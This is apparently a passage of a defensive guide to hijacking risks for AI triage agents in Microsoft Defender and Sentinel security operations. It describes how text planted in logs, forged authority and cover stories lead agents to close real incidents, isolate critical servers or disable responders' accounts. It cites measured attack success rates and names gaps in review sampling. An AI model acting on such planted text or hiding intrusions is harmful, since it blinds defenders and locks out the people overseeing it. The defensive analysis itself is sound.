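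By default, Microsoft's sign-in policy agent can't create policies, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*. A customer can let it create them in report-only mode, which shows a policy's effect without enforcing it, but an administrator has to turn each one on. The only write permission listed for the agent's credentials is for report-only policies. Planted text could still make the agent propose a bad policy, but the agent couldn't switch it on.

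The company could run proposed suppression rules in a similar trial mode. At 1,000 alerts a day, the SIEM holds about 30,000 from the past month, and software could list every one the rule would have hidden. A reviewer who expects the rule to match one developer's tool will be suspicious if the list includes alerts from a domain controller.

Forced expiry limits the damage from exceptions that people forget. Sentinel's automation rules expire after 24 hours by default, but whoever creates the rule can choose a later date, so the company would have to enforce the limit itself. Microsoft also lets customers set an expiry date on a file indicator. Microsoft's steps for creating antivirus exclusions through its device-management service include no expiry setting, so the company would have to schedule their removal.

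Exceptions should expire a fixed time after they are created, even if they are still in use. *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries* (Khan, 2024) describes an option in Microsoft's email security product that removes an allow entry 45 days after its last use. An entry counts as used each time it overrides the filter's verdict that an item is malicious. This option removes abandoned entries, but an intruder can prevent an entry from expiring by continuing to use it.

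Expiry can also be a nuisance. In a question on Microsoft's forum, *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, an administrator complains that every 45 days staff stop receiving legitimate DocuSign emails until the administrator renews the entry. Letting the agent handle renewals could prevent these interruptions, but a hijacked agent could then keep its own exception in force indefinitely.

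Software outside the model has to limit how broad an exception can be, because the security products allow very broad ones. Microsoft's identity platform, for example, accepts a trusted range of up to about 8.4 million addresses. The company could let its agent request exceptions for single hashes on single laptops, and reject any request that involves a folder, a wildcard or one of the 200 servers. It would also need to cap the number of requests. Defender allows 15,000 indicators per customer, so an agent without a cap could build a broad exception out of thousands of narrow ones.

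A second reviewer helps most when the exception has to be broad or permanent. Lecomte recommends sending exceptions through a deployment system that won't apply a change until another person approves it. He found this hard to arrange across Microsoft's products because, when he wrote, only Sentinel had broad programming support. He also warns that the overhead is too much for some organisations. At the invented company, reviewing five proposals a day at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes. The reviewer should spend that time on the original alerts, because a hijacked agent would also have written the explanation attached to the proposal.

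## Closing or downgrading real incidents

A hijacked agent can hide an intrusion by closing the alert after it appears, just as the invented company's agent closes 900 other alerts that day. Unlike a suppression rule, a closure affects only one case, so the intruder may have to manipulate the agent again when he sets off the next alert. But the agent already has the permission it needs, because closing alerts is its job.

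### What the fields of a case control

Microsoft Defender groups related alerts into incidents. Microsoft's guide to managing incidents describes four fields that affect who works on an incident and when.

| Field | Effect on people | Effect on software |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Analysts working through open incidents won't see a resolved one | Resolving an incident also resolves all its active alerts |
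| Severity | Helps analysts decide what to work on first | Can decide whether an automatic step runs |
| Classification | Records a real attack, expected activity or a false positive | Helps tune Defender's later detections |
| Owner | Shows which person or group has the incident | Gives all the incident's alerts the same owner |

These fields also affect other systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, Sentinel's automation rules can run when an incident's status, severity or owner changes, and can start a playbook. The invented company might have one rule that pages the on-call analyst when an incident becomes high severity, and another that reconnects an isolated laptop when its incident closes. Microsoft also supplies playbooks that copy status and severity changes into an outside ticketing system, so a false change in Sentinel can appear there too.

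Microsoft lets customers choose which email notifications they receive by alert severity, alert source and device group, so an email about a new incident might go out before the agent closes it. That gives the SOC a chance to notice, but an analyst who opens the link and finds the incident resolved has little reason to look further.

### Closing, downgrading, merging and reassigning

Closing an incident is the most direct way to hide it, but it leaves a false verdict that a reviewer can check. Downgrading is harder to spot because the incident stays open and severity is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose the agent leaves analysts 100 incidents a day and they deal with the 80 most severe. An incident the agent has moved from high to low might then wait until the next day, or indefinitely. Raising the severity of harmless incidents could also delay work on real ones by keeping analysts busy.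 Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists such decoy investigations among the effects of planting text in logs.

A merge can hide a real incident inside a harmless one. Microsoft Defender automatically merges incidents that it finds to be related. According to Microsoft, the alerts move to the surviving incident, along with the computers and accounts linked to them. The old incident gets a "Redirected" tag and keeps its comments and activity log. If a case system let a hijacked agent choose what to merge, the agent could move an intruder's alerts into a case about a planned security test. An analyst who opened that case would see the alerts but not a warning that a colleague had left on the original incident.

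A hijacked agent can hide an incident without changing its status or severity by reassigning it to someone who is on leave, or to a team that doesn't handle such cases. Everyone else then assumes that a colleague has it. A playbook that messages each new owner helps, but when software changes the owner through Sentinel's API, the automation rule that triggers the playbook detects the change only if the request includes the new owner's account name or ID. The company should have its agent reassign a test incident and check that the message arrives.

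### Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, an extended version of its Phishing Triage Agent, starts automatically when Defender creates an alert of a type the customer has switched on. The agent assigns the alert to itself, tags the incident "Agent" and examines the evidence. If it judges the alert malicious, it records a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. Otherwise, it records a false positive and resolves the alert. It adds an explanation to the incident either way. The documented sequence has no approval step before the agent resolves an alert.

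The supported alerts include emails that staff report as phishing, so the attacker may have written the whole message the agent judges. The alerts in preview include possible log tampering, possible disabling of security tools, and an account compromised after a password spray, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts. Wrongly closing any of these could hide a serious intrusion.

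For cloud and identity alerts, the agent needs the Alerts (manage) permission and permission to read Security Copilot and basic security data. For phishing alerts, it also needs permission to read email and its metadata. Microsoft says the agent uses Alerts (manage) to classify alerts and to prevent anything else from overriding their status.

Microsoft recommends creating a new Entra identity specifically for the agent. The setup wizard then lists existing roles with the required permissions, or creates a new role. A new role is safer because an existing one might include other permissions.

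The alternative is to connect an existing user account, whose permissions the agent inherits in full. If an administrator chose an analyst's account with Response (manage), the agent's credentials would also permit isolating computers. Microsoft advises using a dedicated account with minimal permissions. It also warns that connecting a user account doesn't work with Entra's tools for granting temporary privileges, because the agent has to run continuously. A dedicated identity also lets analysts filter the incident queue by the agent's name. If the agent shared an account with a person, a reviewer would struggle to tell which of them had closed an incident.

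### What reopening a case doesn't restore

Microsoft stated in an FAQ on six early Security Copilot agents that none of them "takes action that can't be undone". Three of them, including the phishing agent, triage alerts, and Microsoft cited changing an alert's status as an example of an action that is easy to reverse. Of the other three, one prepares groups of security patches without installing them, one sends a weekly threat briefing, and one drafts changes to sign-in policies.

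Reopening a closed incident restores its status but doesn't undo what an intruder did while it was closed. An analyst can reopen it in seconds, and Defender's activity log records who or what closed it. But suppose a hijacked agent closes the finance laptop's alert at 2 a.m. and a reviewer reopens it at 10 a.m. If an analyst would otherwise have isolated the laptop by 2.30, the intruder has gained seven and a half hours, in which he might have copied its files and moved on to a server.

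Someone may also have to reverse some effects of the closure separately. If it started the playbook that reconnects isolated laptops, the SOC has to isolate this laptop again. Microsoft's agent can also store analysts' feedback on phishing verdicts as lessons for later verdicts. If an analyst misread a case and taught the agent that the email was harmless, a security administrator would have to reject the lesson, because correcting the case wouldn't remove it.

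When a company records how reversible an action is, it should include how long it would take to notice that the action was wrong, because almost all the harm from a false closure happens before anyone notices it.

### How planted text changed verdicts on security logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often text planted in security logs misled GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model's three tasks were labelling each log, summarising the incident and recommending a response. They tested every combination of these tasks with four kinds of planted text and four setups, for 48 conditions in total. Each condition used 200 synthetic logs, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and attempts to inject database commands. Each of those 120 carried planted text in one field an attacker could control, such as a web address or an attempted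 username.

The text took four forms: a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, a message that falsely claimed a SOC administrator's authority, an imitation of the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, and an instruction disguised as encoded data.

The weakest setup passed the logs to the model with no warning. The other three marked each field and told the model that the field's contents were data. One of these also filtered out suspicious keywords, and another restricted the model's output to fixed answers. The table gives the success rate of the most effective kind of planted text in each case.

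| Setup | Attack labelled benign | Misleading summary | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The main rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 17% and 22% could be due to chance, but the fall from 68% to 17% is much too large for that.

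The 68% came from forged authority and the 96% from the imitation verdict. Blunt orders never got an attack labelled benign, and disguised instructions failed at every task. The rate of unsafe advice ranged from 0 to 39% across conditions. Restricting the model to fixed answers cut the average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text from 26.6% to 11.8%. It can't do more because it limits what the model writes after the model has already read the forged claim.

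Most of the misleading summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Few called it benign outright, so software that searched the agent's output for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of them. An analyst who relied on such a summary might close the case, so even an agent that only advises can cause a false closure.

The experiment tested only one model, which had no tools and couldn't close anything. The logs were synthetic, and the planted text didn't adapt to the model's answers. Models vary widely in how often they follow planted instructions. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs and run repair commands. When the models had permission to act, the share of planted commands they ran ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

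### Tests in which the model decides

In newer tests, models dismissed many real attacks even without planted text. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave GPT-4.1 a working SIEM and 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a recorded attack. The model chose its own searches and then dismissed or escalated each alert. Across five ways of organising the investigation, it dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Almost all of the attack alerts came from scans of a website, so the rates might differ for other attacks, such as ransomware.

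*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested newer models and counted whole attacks instead of single alerts. It counted an attack as lost only if the model closed every alert that pointed to it. In a simulated company of 200 people, earlier detection stages had found 39 attacks. Gemini 4 lost 12 of them (31%), and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite lost 17 (44%). Both models also removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is why a SOC would want them.

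Canale then tried planted text. Fixed instructions caused flash-lite to close only one case and Gemini 4 to close none. Using a second model as the attacker worked better. It wrote text for fields the intruder controlled, saw the verdict and tried again. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 cases without planted text, and 34 when the attacker had up to eight attempts per case. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without planted text and 8 after the attacker's first attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that number.

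The texts that worked were cover stories that a person might also have believed, such as a claim that a suspicious program was part of approved maintenance. They contained no instructions, so telling the model to treat every field as data didn't help.

A real intruder would have a harder time in one way, because he wouldn't normally see each verdict. Failed attempts are also risky for him, because most of the attacker's attempts in the test led the model to call the case malicious.

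These mistakes make a hijack harder to recognise. If an agent already closes a third of real attacks by mistake, one more wrong closure won't look like manipulation. An intruder also may not need to plant instructions for the agent, because it may close the alert anyway. A company that lets an agent close alerts accepts the risk of both mistaken and manipulated closures, and its reviews have to catch both kinds.

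### How much a sample catches

Suppose analysts at the invented company review a random 5% of the agent's 900 daily closures. At ten minutes each, the 45 reviews take seven and a half hours. A single false closure has a 5% chance of being reviewed.

An intruder who sets off several alerts is more likely to have a false closure reviewed. If the agent falsely closes ten alerts and each closure has an independent 5% chance of review, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The sample includes an average of only 0.5 of the ten, so a reviewer who finds one has to investigate further to find the rest. To raise the chance of sampling at least one to 90%, the company would have to review about 21% of closures, which would take 31 hours of review a day.

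The 40% chance of detection holds only if reviewers recognise every false closure they see and the agent closes the ten alerts separately. If reviewers recognise 80% of false closures, the chance falls to about 34%. If the agent resolves one incident containing all ten alerts and the team samples by incident, it falls to 5%.

If a review of 900 randomly chosen closures finds no false ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.33% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 900 closures a day, that would be three false closures a day. An intruder who arrives after the review can also change the rate.

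### Which closures to review first

The company can use the same 45 reviews better. Suppose 30 of the day's closures involve servers or administrators' accounts. Analysts could review all 30 soon after they happen and draw the other 15 at random from the remaining 870. They would then review every false closure on a domain controller, while a false closure on an ordinary laptop would have about a 1.7% chance of being reviewed. The random reviews are still necessary, because without them an intruder could look for a kind of alert that nobody checks.

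The software that picks the 30 should use information the agent can't change, such as a separate list of servers and each alert's original severity. Device tags are a poor choice because Alerts (manage) lets the agent edit them. The agent's stated confidence is also a poor choice because planted text can change it. Some small models that Canale trained stated 90% confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones.

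Closures that followed empty searches also deserve priority. When no search returned any records, four of the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Across all five methods, 18% of the dismissals made without any records were wrong (211 of 1,148), while their other figures imply a rate of about 9% for the remaining dismissals. The company's software can count empty searches from the tool logs without relying on the agent's explanation.

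Canale's cover stories suggest that if a closure depends on a claimed approval or a ticket number, the reviewer should look for it in the ticketing system. The reviewer should also check what else the agent has recently closed for the same computer or account, since one intrusion often causes several alerts.

A sample of closures won't include incidents that the agent has downgraded, merged or reassigned. To catch some of these, the company could set a Sentinel automation rule to notify the shift leader when an incident's severity changes from high.

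Analysts can decide on the most dangerous alerts before the agent does. In Canale's complete system, alerts above a set risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in three further runs. A simpler option for customers of Microsoft's agent is to turn it off for a whole group of alerts, such as cloud or identity alerts, and leave those to people.

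## Isolating critical hosts and disabling responders' accounts

Isolating a computer or disabling an account can stop an intruder within seconds, so a SOC has good reason to let an agent do both. But a hijacked agent can do serious harm by isolating a domain controller or backup server, or by disabling the accounts of the people who respond to incidents.

### What each action stops

An isolated laptop keeps running its programs, including any malware, and the user can still open local files. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, Defender also continues to monitor it. Full isolation blocks all network traffic except Defender's own, while the selective mode described in Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* lets chosen programs or addresses through.

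If the laptop is switched off, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. An isolation request that a hijacked agent makes on Friday evening could therefore take effect on Monday morning, after the SOC has stopped the agent.

Disabling an account blocks new sign-ins, but someone already signed in may keep access for a while. Entra gives each user an access token, which opens a service, and a refresh token, which obtains the next access token. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that administrators can revoke refresh tokens but not access tokens, which last an hour by default. Microsoft has been adding a faster check to its Office services, so some may cut the user off sooner.

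| Action | What it stops | What continues | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Network connections | Local programs and the EDR link | Release it through the EDR service |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins | Open sessions, often for up to an hour | Enable the account in each directory |
| Revoke sessions | Renewal of open sessions | Current access tokens and the account itself | The user signs in again |
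| Reset a password | Sign-ins with the old password | Possibly sessions that are already open | Give the user a new password |

The permission inventory should list separately each action the agent can take on an account. Microsoft's emergency instructions, as recorded in *Users Revoke Access* (2026), have separate steps for disabling the account, revoking its sessions and disabling the user's registered devices. Revoking an analyst's sessions delays her by a minute, whereas a password reset at night could lock her out until she reaches the help desk. An intruder who learns the new password might also be able to sign in.

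Many companies keep two linked copies of each account, one in Entra and one in Active Directory, the directory that the domain controllers hold. ThreatDefence's *Solving AD-Synced Identity Containment Challenge* warns that if a SOC disables only the Entra copy, synchronisation can enable it again. Similarly, if a hijacked agent disabled both copies and a responder restores only the Entra copy, synchronisation may disable it again.

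### Isolating the wrong computer

Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes domain controllers as the backbone of a company's internal network. The invented company has four. If the agent isolated one, the other three would take over and few people would notice. If it isolated all four, staff could probably still sign in to their own laptops, because Windows stores recent sign-ins. But they would start to lose access to file servers and internal applications. Domain controllers usually also look up the addresses of internal computers, so systems that need no sign-in could fail too.

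A single request to isolate a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, cuts off every virtual machine on it. If the company ran its four domain controllers on two such servers, two requests would disconnect them all, though neither request would be aimed at a domain controller. Any list of protected computers therefore has to include the servers that host them.

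An isolated backup server keeps its existing copies but can't make new ones or restore old ones. Staff may not notice until the nightly backup fails. The server is a valuable target for an intruder about to run ransomware, because the company can't restore its files until someone reconnects it.

In a hospital, an isolated workstation stays on, but a nurse can't use it to look up a patient's allergies. In a factory, operators may lose sight of a process that is still running, or a safety system may react to the missing data by stopping the process. The Washington Post reported that in 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated a computer on the business network, and that restarting it reset data on the control system. Safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down. Isolation doesn't restart a computer, but it can also interrupt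 data. The agent should not be able to isolate computers that supervise machinery unless the plant's engineers have tested what happens when each one disconnects.

### False evidence without instructions

An intruder may be able to get the agent to isolate a computer or disable an analyst's account without instructing it to, just by making the computer look infected or the account look stolen. False evidence can make a healthy system look dangerous, just as Canale's cover stories made real attacks look harmless.

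Some of this evidence can be genuine. Anyone who knows an analyst's username can cause failed sign-ins to her account, and the logs will record them accurately. The agent's only mistake would be to conclude that it should disable the account. As with the cover stories, the attacker gives the model no instruction to ignore.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, treats compromised evidence as a separate threat from planted instructions. The survey also found that the research evidence for such agents is fairly strong when they read and diagnose, but much less complete when they change systems. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes the survey's proposed defence, in which the model drafts a change and a gate outside the model's control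 decides whether to apply it. To stop a false isolation, such a gate has to take into account what the target does for the company as well as how suspicious it looks.

In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) tested whether false evidence could make Microsoft's automatic attack disruption act against the organization using it. This Defender feature contains computers and accounts without waiting for an analyst. Microsoft says it combines several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, but it isn't a security agent that reads a case and chooses among tools.

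CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an attacker working through several of them. Once the activity passed Defender's confidence thresholds, the automatic response disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain. No log contained an instruction to do this. The test shows that a series of individually reasonable decisions can lock everyone out, but not how easily someone could cause this at a large company, because the network was small and an intruder would need enough access to produce similar activity.

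### When responders lose access first

The order of the agent's actions determines who can reverse them. Suppose the invented company's agent can isolate any computer and disable accounts, and that six analysts and three identity administrators can undo what it does.

If the agent isolates the domain controllers but leaves responders' accounts alone, the on-call analyst can release the controllers through Defender's cloud portal. This works only if her cloud sign-in doesn't depend on those controllers to check her password, which varies by company.

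Suppose the agent disables the nine accounts and revokes their sessions at 2 a.m., then isolates the domain controllers two minutes later. The on-call analyst is paged but can't sign in. A colleague who already has the portal open may be able to work until her access token expires, at 3 a.m. at the latest. If her role allows it, she should stop the agent first, because it could otherwise disable any account she restores. She should then enable an identity administrator's account, which will still work after her own session ends. If she releases the domain controllers first and her session expires, the team will still be locked out.

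Once the last session ends, the usual fallbacks may fail too. Staff who use the disabled accounts for email and chat can't easily coordinate. Defender offers a script for manually releasing an isolated Windows computer, but an administrator has to download it from the portal, which nobody can sign in to. The agent, which is still reading the intruder's text, might be the only identity left with permission to enable accounts.

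Giving each administrator a second, more privileged account may not help either. Microsoft (2026) announced in August that Defender would let security teams act on all the supported accounts linked to one person in a single workflow, for example by disabling them. This helps when an intruder has stolen several of someone's accounts, but an agent with access to the workflow could disable an administrator's everyday and privileged accounts together.

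### Disruption and delay

An intruder who wants disruption for its own sake will try to affect as many people as possible for as long as possible. Isolating all 4,800 non-server endpoints would cause the 9,600 lost working hours in the damage estimate, and everyone would notice.

An intruder who wants to delay the response to a real intrusion can do so with far fewer actions. Locking out nine responders for an hour takes away nine working hours, about a thousandth of the time lost in the mass isolation. But if ransomware is spreading during that hour, the delay could do far more damage than the mass isolation. A cap of 40 actions wouldn't prevent the lockout, because the agent needs only nine, so the company has to protect those nine accounts by name.

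CSO Online quotes Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, as warning that attackers can use poorly configured automation to "delay response by disrupting accounts used by administrators". A SOC that finds its own accounts disabled should therefore look for an intrusion elsewhere while it restores them.

Automatic containment can also delay responders without locking them out. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several computers. Analysts didn't realise Defender had done this and thought an intruder was spreading, so they called in the security leadership. The detection was correct and nobody had manipulated Defender, but its response still distracted the people who should have been investigating.

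### Reversing a mass isolation

The company's inventory allows about an hour to reconnect isolated computers, which is too short for a mass isolation. Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* lists a limit of 1,500 calls an hour, so releasing 4,800 computers this way would take about three hours.

Some computers might not respond to the release command. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that an isolated computer can lose contact with the service that would release it, for example if it reaches the internet through certain proxies or sends all its traffic through a VPN. An administrator then has to copy the release script to the computer and run it there. Each script works on only one computer and expires after three days. If a tenth of the 4,800 computers got stuck and each took 15 minutes to release, the work would take 120 hours, plus any travel.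 The company can estimate what share of its computers would get stuck by isolating and releasing a few laptops on each kind of connection it uses.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows how much disruption an action through security software can cause, although the failure involved no attacker or AI agent. CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its EDR software and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Withdrawing the update didn't repair computers that couldn't start, so staff had to fix many of them by hand.

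A hijacked agent at one company couldn't reach 8.5 million computers, the number that crashed in the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Most of the computers it isolated would also be easier to restore, because isolation leaves them running. But if computers have lost contact with the service that could repair them, recovery depends, as it did in the outage, on how many people can get to the machines.

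### What vendors say about mistakes and exclusions

Microsoft argues for automatic isolation with a case from QNET, a direct-selling company. An attacker had started running malicious code on one computer, and Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alert. The decision took 102 of those seconds. If Defender had waited ten minutes for an analyst's approval, the attacker would have had nearly six times as long. Microsoft chose this single case, but a company that removes automatic isolation does give attackers more time.

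Microsoft says its automatic containment is at least 99% precise, meaning no more than about one action in 100 responds to a false alarm. If the invented company had 60 such actions a year, it could expect up to 0.6 mistaken ones. But the 99% figure comes from ordinary production data, and precision could be lower against an intruder who is trying to trigger containment. The figure also doesn't measure whether an action did more good than harm. In Enriquez's test, the activity was the kind Defender is supposed to stop, so even disabling all 18 accounts might not lower its precision.

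Vendors disagree about exempting important systems. Trend Micro recommends excluding critical endpoints from certain response actions because the actions could obstruct key operations. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, groups of devices and addresses, but *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it because exclusions can make the feature less effective against sophisticated attacks. As a compromise for domain controllers, Defender can limit its blocking to certain ports and directions of traffic, which restricts the attack while keeping the controller working. Microsoft told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on and make targeted exclusions where they need them.

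A separate security agent that calls the ordinary isolation function isn't bound by this compromise or by Microsoft's restrictions unless the company adds similar limits. Microsoft's exclusions apply to actions triggered by its attack disruption feature, and its automatic isolation currently covers only workstations.

The company could also make each isolation end after a set time, as Microsoft's automatic isolation does. If an agent isolated 40 laptops and locked out the analysts, the laptops would still reconnect automatically. An infected laptop would reconnect too, so an analyst would have to review each isolation before it expired and extend it if necessary.

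### Emergency accounts

Microsoft advises every organisation to create two or more emergency access accounts, for use only when normal administrators can't sign in. These accounts have the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra, so any one of them can restore the other administrators' access. They should exist only in Entra, so they still work when the domain controllers are unreachable.

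Emergency accounts are useful in a hijack only if the agent can't disable them, reset their passwords or change the sign-in policies that apply to them. To check this safely, the company can create a temporary account with the same role and have the agent try each action on it. The company should also exclude the real emergency accounts from automatic attack disruption. Microsoft generally warns against exclusions, but that warning applies less here because nobody should be using these accounts on a normal day.

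The company should have a separate emergency account for Active Directory, because a cloud account may not be able to repair it. According to Microsoft, Defender's identity sensor acts by default through the domain controller's system account, which can disable even a domain administrator's account, so the company should exclude the Active Directory emergency account from automatic responses too.

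Responders should keep the credentials somewhere they can reach without their usual accounts, such as an office safe, rather than in a password manager that uses the same sign-in system. An intruder would value these accounts highly, so any use of one should send a message directly to several people's phones. If that alert went through the security agent, a hijacked agent could close it.

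## Running commands and scripts on endpoints

Live response is an EDR function that lets an operator run commands, move files or run scripts on a remote computer. With its most powerful form, a hijacked agent could do almost anything to a computer that an administrator could. This makes live response more open-ended than isolating a computer or disabling an account, which have fixed effects that the company can work out in advance.

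### How a command reaches a computer

To see which programs are running on the finance laptop, an analyst opens a session in the Defender portal and types a command. According to Appel's *How to troubleshoot Live Response in Defender for Endpoint*, Microsoft's cloud then sends a push notification to the laptop, where Defender's sensor is always running. The sensor starts a second program, which carries out the command and returns the result to the portal. The analyst doesn't need an account on the laptop.

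Scripts come from a library that the whole company shares. When the analyst runs one, the laptop downloads a copy, checks its hash and starts it. An agent can do the same through Defender's API by sending the laptop's identifier and the script's name.

The command runs with the EDR software's privileges, not the sender's. *EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, 2025) tested four EDR products, and in all four the console ran commands as SYSTEM, the account that Windows uses for its own core services. SYSTEM can read and change nearly everything on the computer. The EDR software is a deputy too, because it uses its own authority to carry out any request with valid credentials.

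### What each tier allows

Vendors usually divide live response into tiers, but they draw the lines in different places.

| What the operator can do | Tier in Microsoft Defender | Tier in CrowdStrike Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| List files and running programs, read settings | Basic | Read-only |
| Download files from the computer | Basic | Active responder |
| Delete files or stop malicious programs | Advanced | Active responder |
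| Run scripts from the library | Advanced | Active responder, if an administrator has shared the script |
| Copy programs to the computer and run them | Advanced | Admin |

The lower tiers can be more powerful than their names or some descriptions suggest. Defender's basic tier lets its holder download files of up to 3 GB each, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike's reference for programmers says its middle tier, active responder, can stop programs, run scripts, change the Windows registry, copy the computer's memory and shut down the computer. *Real-Time Response*, a guide to scripting CrowdStrike's product, instead puts stopping programs and running scripts in the admin tier. According to CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response Admin*, whoever uploads a script chooses whether only they can run it, all administrators can, or active responders can too.

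Some products divide the permissions more finely. Carbon Black's *Live Response* has separate permissions for files, the registry and memory, so a company could let an agent read the registry without letting it collect files.

Defender's API is less flexible. Microsoft's *Run live response commands on a device* lists a single permission for copying files to a computer, running scripts there and collecting files from it. A company that wants its agent only to collect files therefore has to let it run scripts as well. The permission's name refers to "a specific machine", but the caller can choose a different machine in each request.

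The API can run only scripts that are already in the library, which limits an agent that can't upload any. But the caller can pass arguments to a script, and some scripts are dangerous with the wrong arguments. Microsoft's example copies the memory of an Office program and downloads the result, but the same script might collect passwords if the caller named another program. A script that executes any text passed to it would remove the limit.

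An agent that can upload scripts is more dangerous, because Defender lets an uploader overwrite a library file with the same name. A hijacked agent could replace a script that analysts trust, and an analyst might run the replacement weeks later. Defender can block PowerShell scripts that lack a valid signature, and the company should leave that check on. That check doesn't cover the Bash scripts that Defender runs on Linux and macOS.

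### Administrator access to 5,000 computers

A script running as SYSTEM can create an administrator account, install software or encrypt the disk. *RTR Admin*, another guide to CrowdStrike's product, describes the top tier as "full read/write access to hosts". At the invented company, an agent with this access to every endpoint effectively has administrator rights on 5,000 computers.

Four of those computers are the domain controllers, which hold every account's password data and distribute settings that the network's other Windows computers apply automatically. A script on a domain controller could disable analysts' accounts or create new administrators, even if the company had denied the agent permission to manage accounts. The permission inventory should therefore list these powers beside advanced live response.

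Microsoft's rate limits slow a hijacked agent down but don't protect the most important computers. The API accepts 10 calls a minute, so reaching all 5,000 endpoints would take more than eight hours. It also allows only 50 sessions at once, so if each script ran for ten minutes, the longest the API allows, the work would take nearly 17 hours. But the agent could start scripts on all four domain controllers in the first minute. CrowdStrike's batch function can send a command to a whole group of computers in one request, and according to its scripting guide, users can also queue commands for computers that are switched off.

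Defender has a separate setting for live response on servers. If the company left the setting off, the agent couldn't use live response on the domain controllers, but neither could analysts during an intrusion. Microsoft recommends turning it on, and a company that does so needs another way to keep the agent off its servers.

Stopping the agent may not stop a command it has already sent. Microsoft warns that cancelling a command in the portal doesn't cancel it on the computer, where changes may continue. After a hijack, the SOC has to check the computers as well as the agent.

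### EvilEDR

Alachkar and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) studied what an attacker could do with ordinary EDR functions. They set up a small company network of Windows 11 computers and a domain controller. Each Windows 11 computer ran Microsoft's antivirus and the company's EDR product, with every protection switched on. The researchers then installed a different EDR product that the attacker controlled. They used four EDR products, which gave 12 pairings of company and attacker products.

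The table shows what each product could do for the attacker.

| Function | Microsoft Defender | Elastic Defend | Sophos EDR | Trend Micro Apex One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands as SYSTEM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run custom scripts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Upload files to the computer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Download files from it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Isolate it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
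| Copy protected password files | Yes | No | No | No |

Sophos and Trend Micro had no upload function, but an attacker could still use console commands to fetch a file from the internet. SYSTEM privileges alone were not enough to copy the password files. Windows blocked the researchers when they tried to do this as SYSTEM with another tool, but Defender's console retrieved the files.

The researchers also recreated ten stages of an attack by Turla, an espionage group, and compared their results with MITRE's earlier tests of the same products. In four stages, including gaining a foothold and keeping it, the company's EDR detected nothing in any of the 12 pairings. It also missed the theft of emails in all nine pairings where the attacker's product could download files. It usually detected familiar attack tools, even when they came through the other product's console, but it did not detect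 a ransomware simulation written by the researchers, which encrypted a folder.

The attackers in this study ran their own EDR, so the study shows what the functions can do, but not that anyone hijacked an agent. They needed administrator rights on each computer to install the EDR. An intruder who hijacks the company's agent could skip the installation, because the company has already installed its EDR on all 5,000 endpoints.

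In other ways, hijacking the company's agent would be worse for the intruder than using their own EDR product. When the researchers isolated a computer through the attacker's product, the company's EDR lost contact with it and listed it as offline. Isolation through the company's own EDR keeps that connection open. The company would also have a record of the commands, because Defender logs each one with its output. The study doesn't show whether an EDR product would raise an alert about commands from its own console, because the commands always came from a different product than the one monitoring for attacks.

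### Planted errors and harmful repairs

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, tested whether a model would use such functions for an attacker. The tests used operations agents, which diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. These agents could read logs and run shell commands, much like a security agent with live response.

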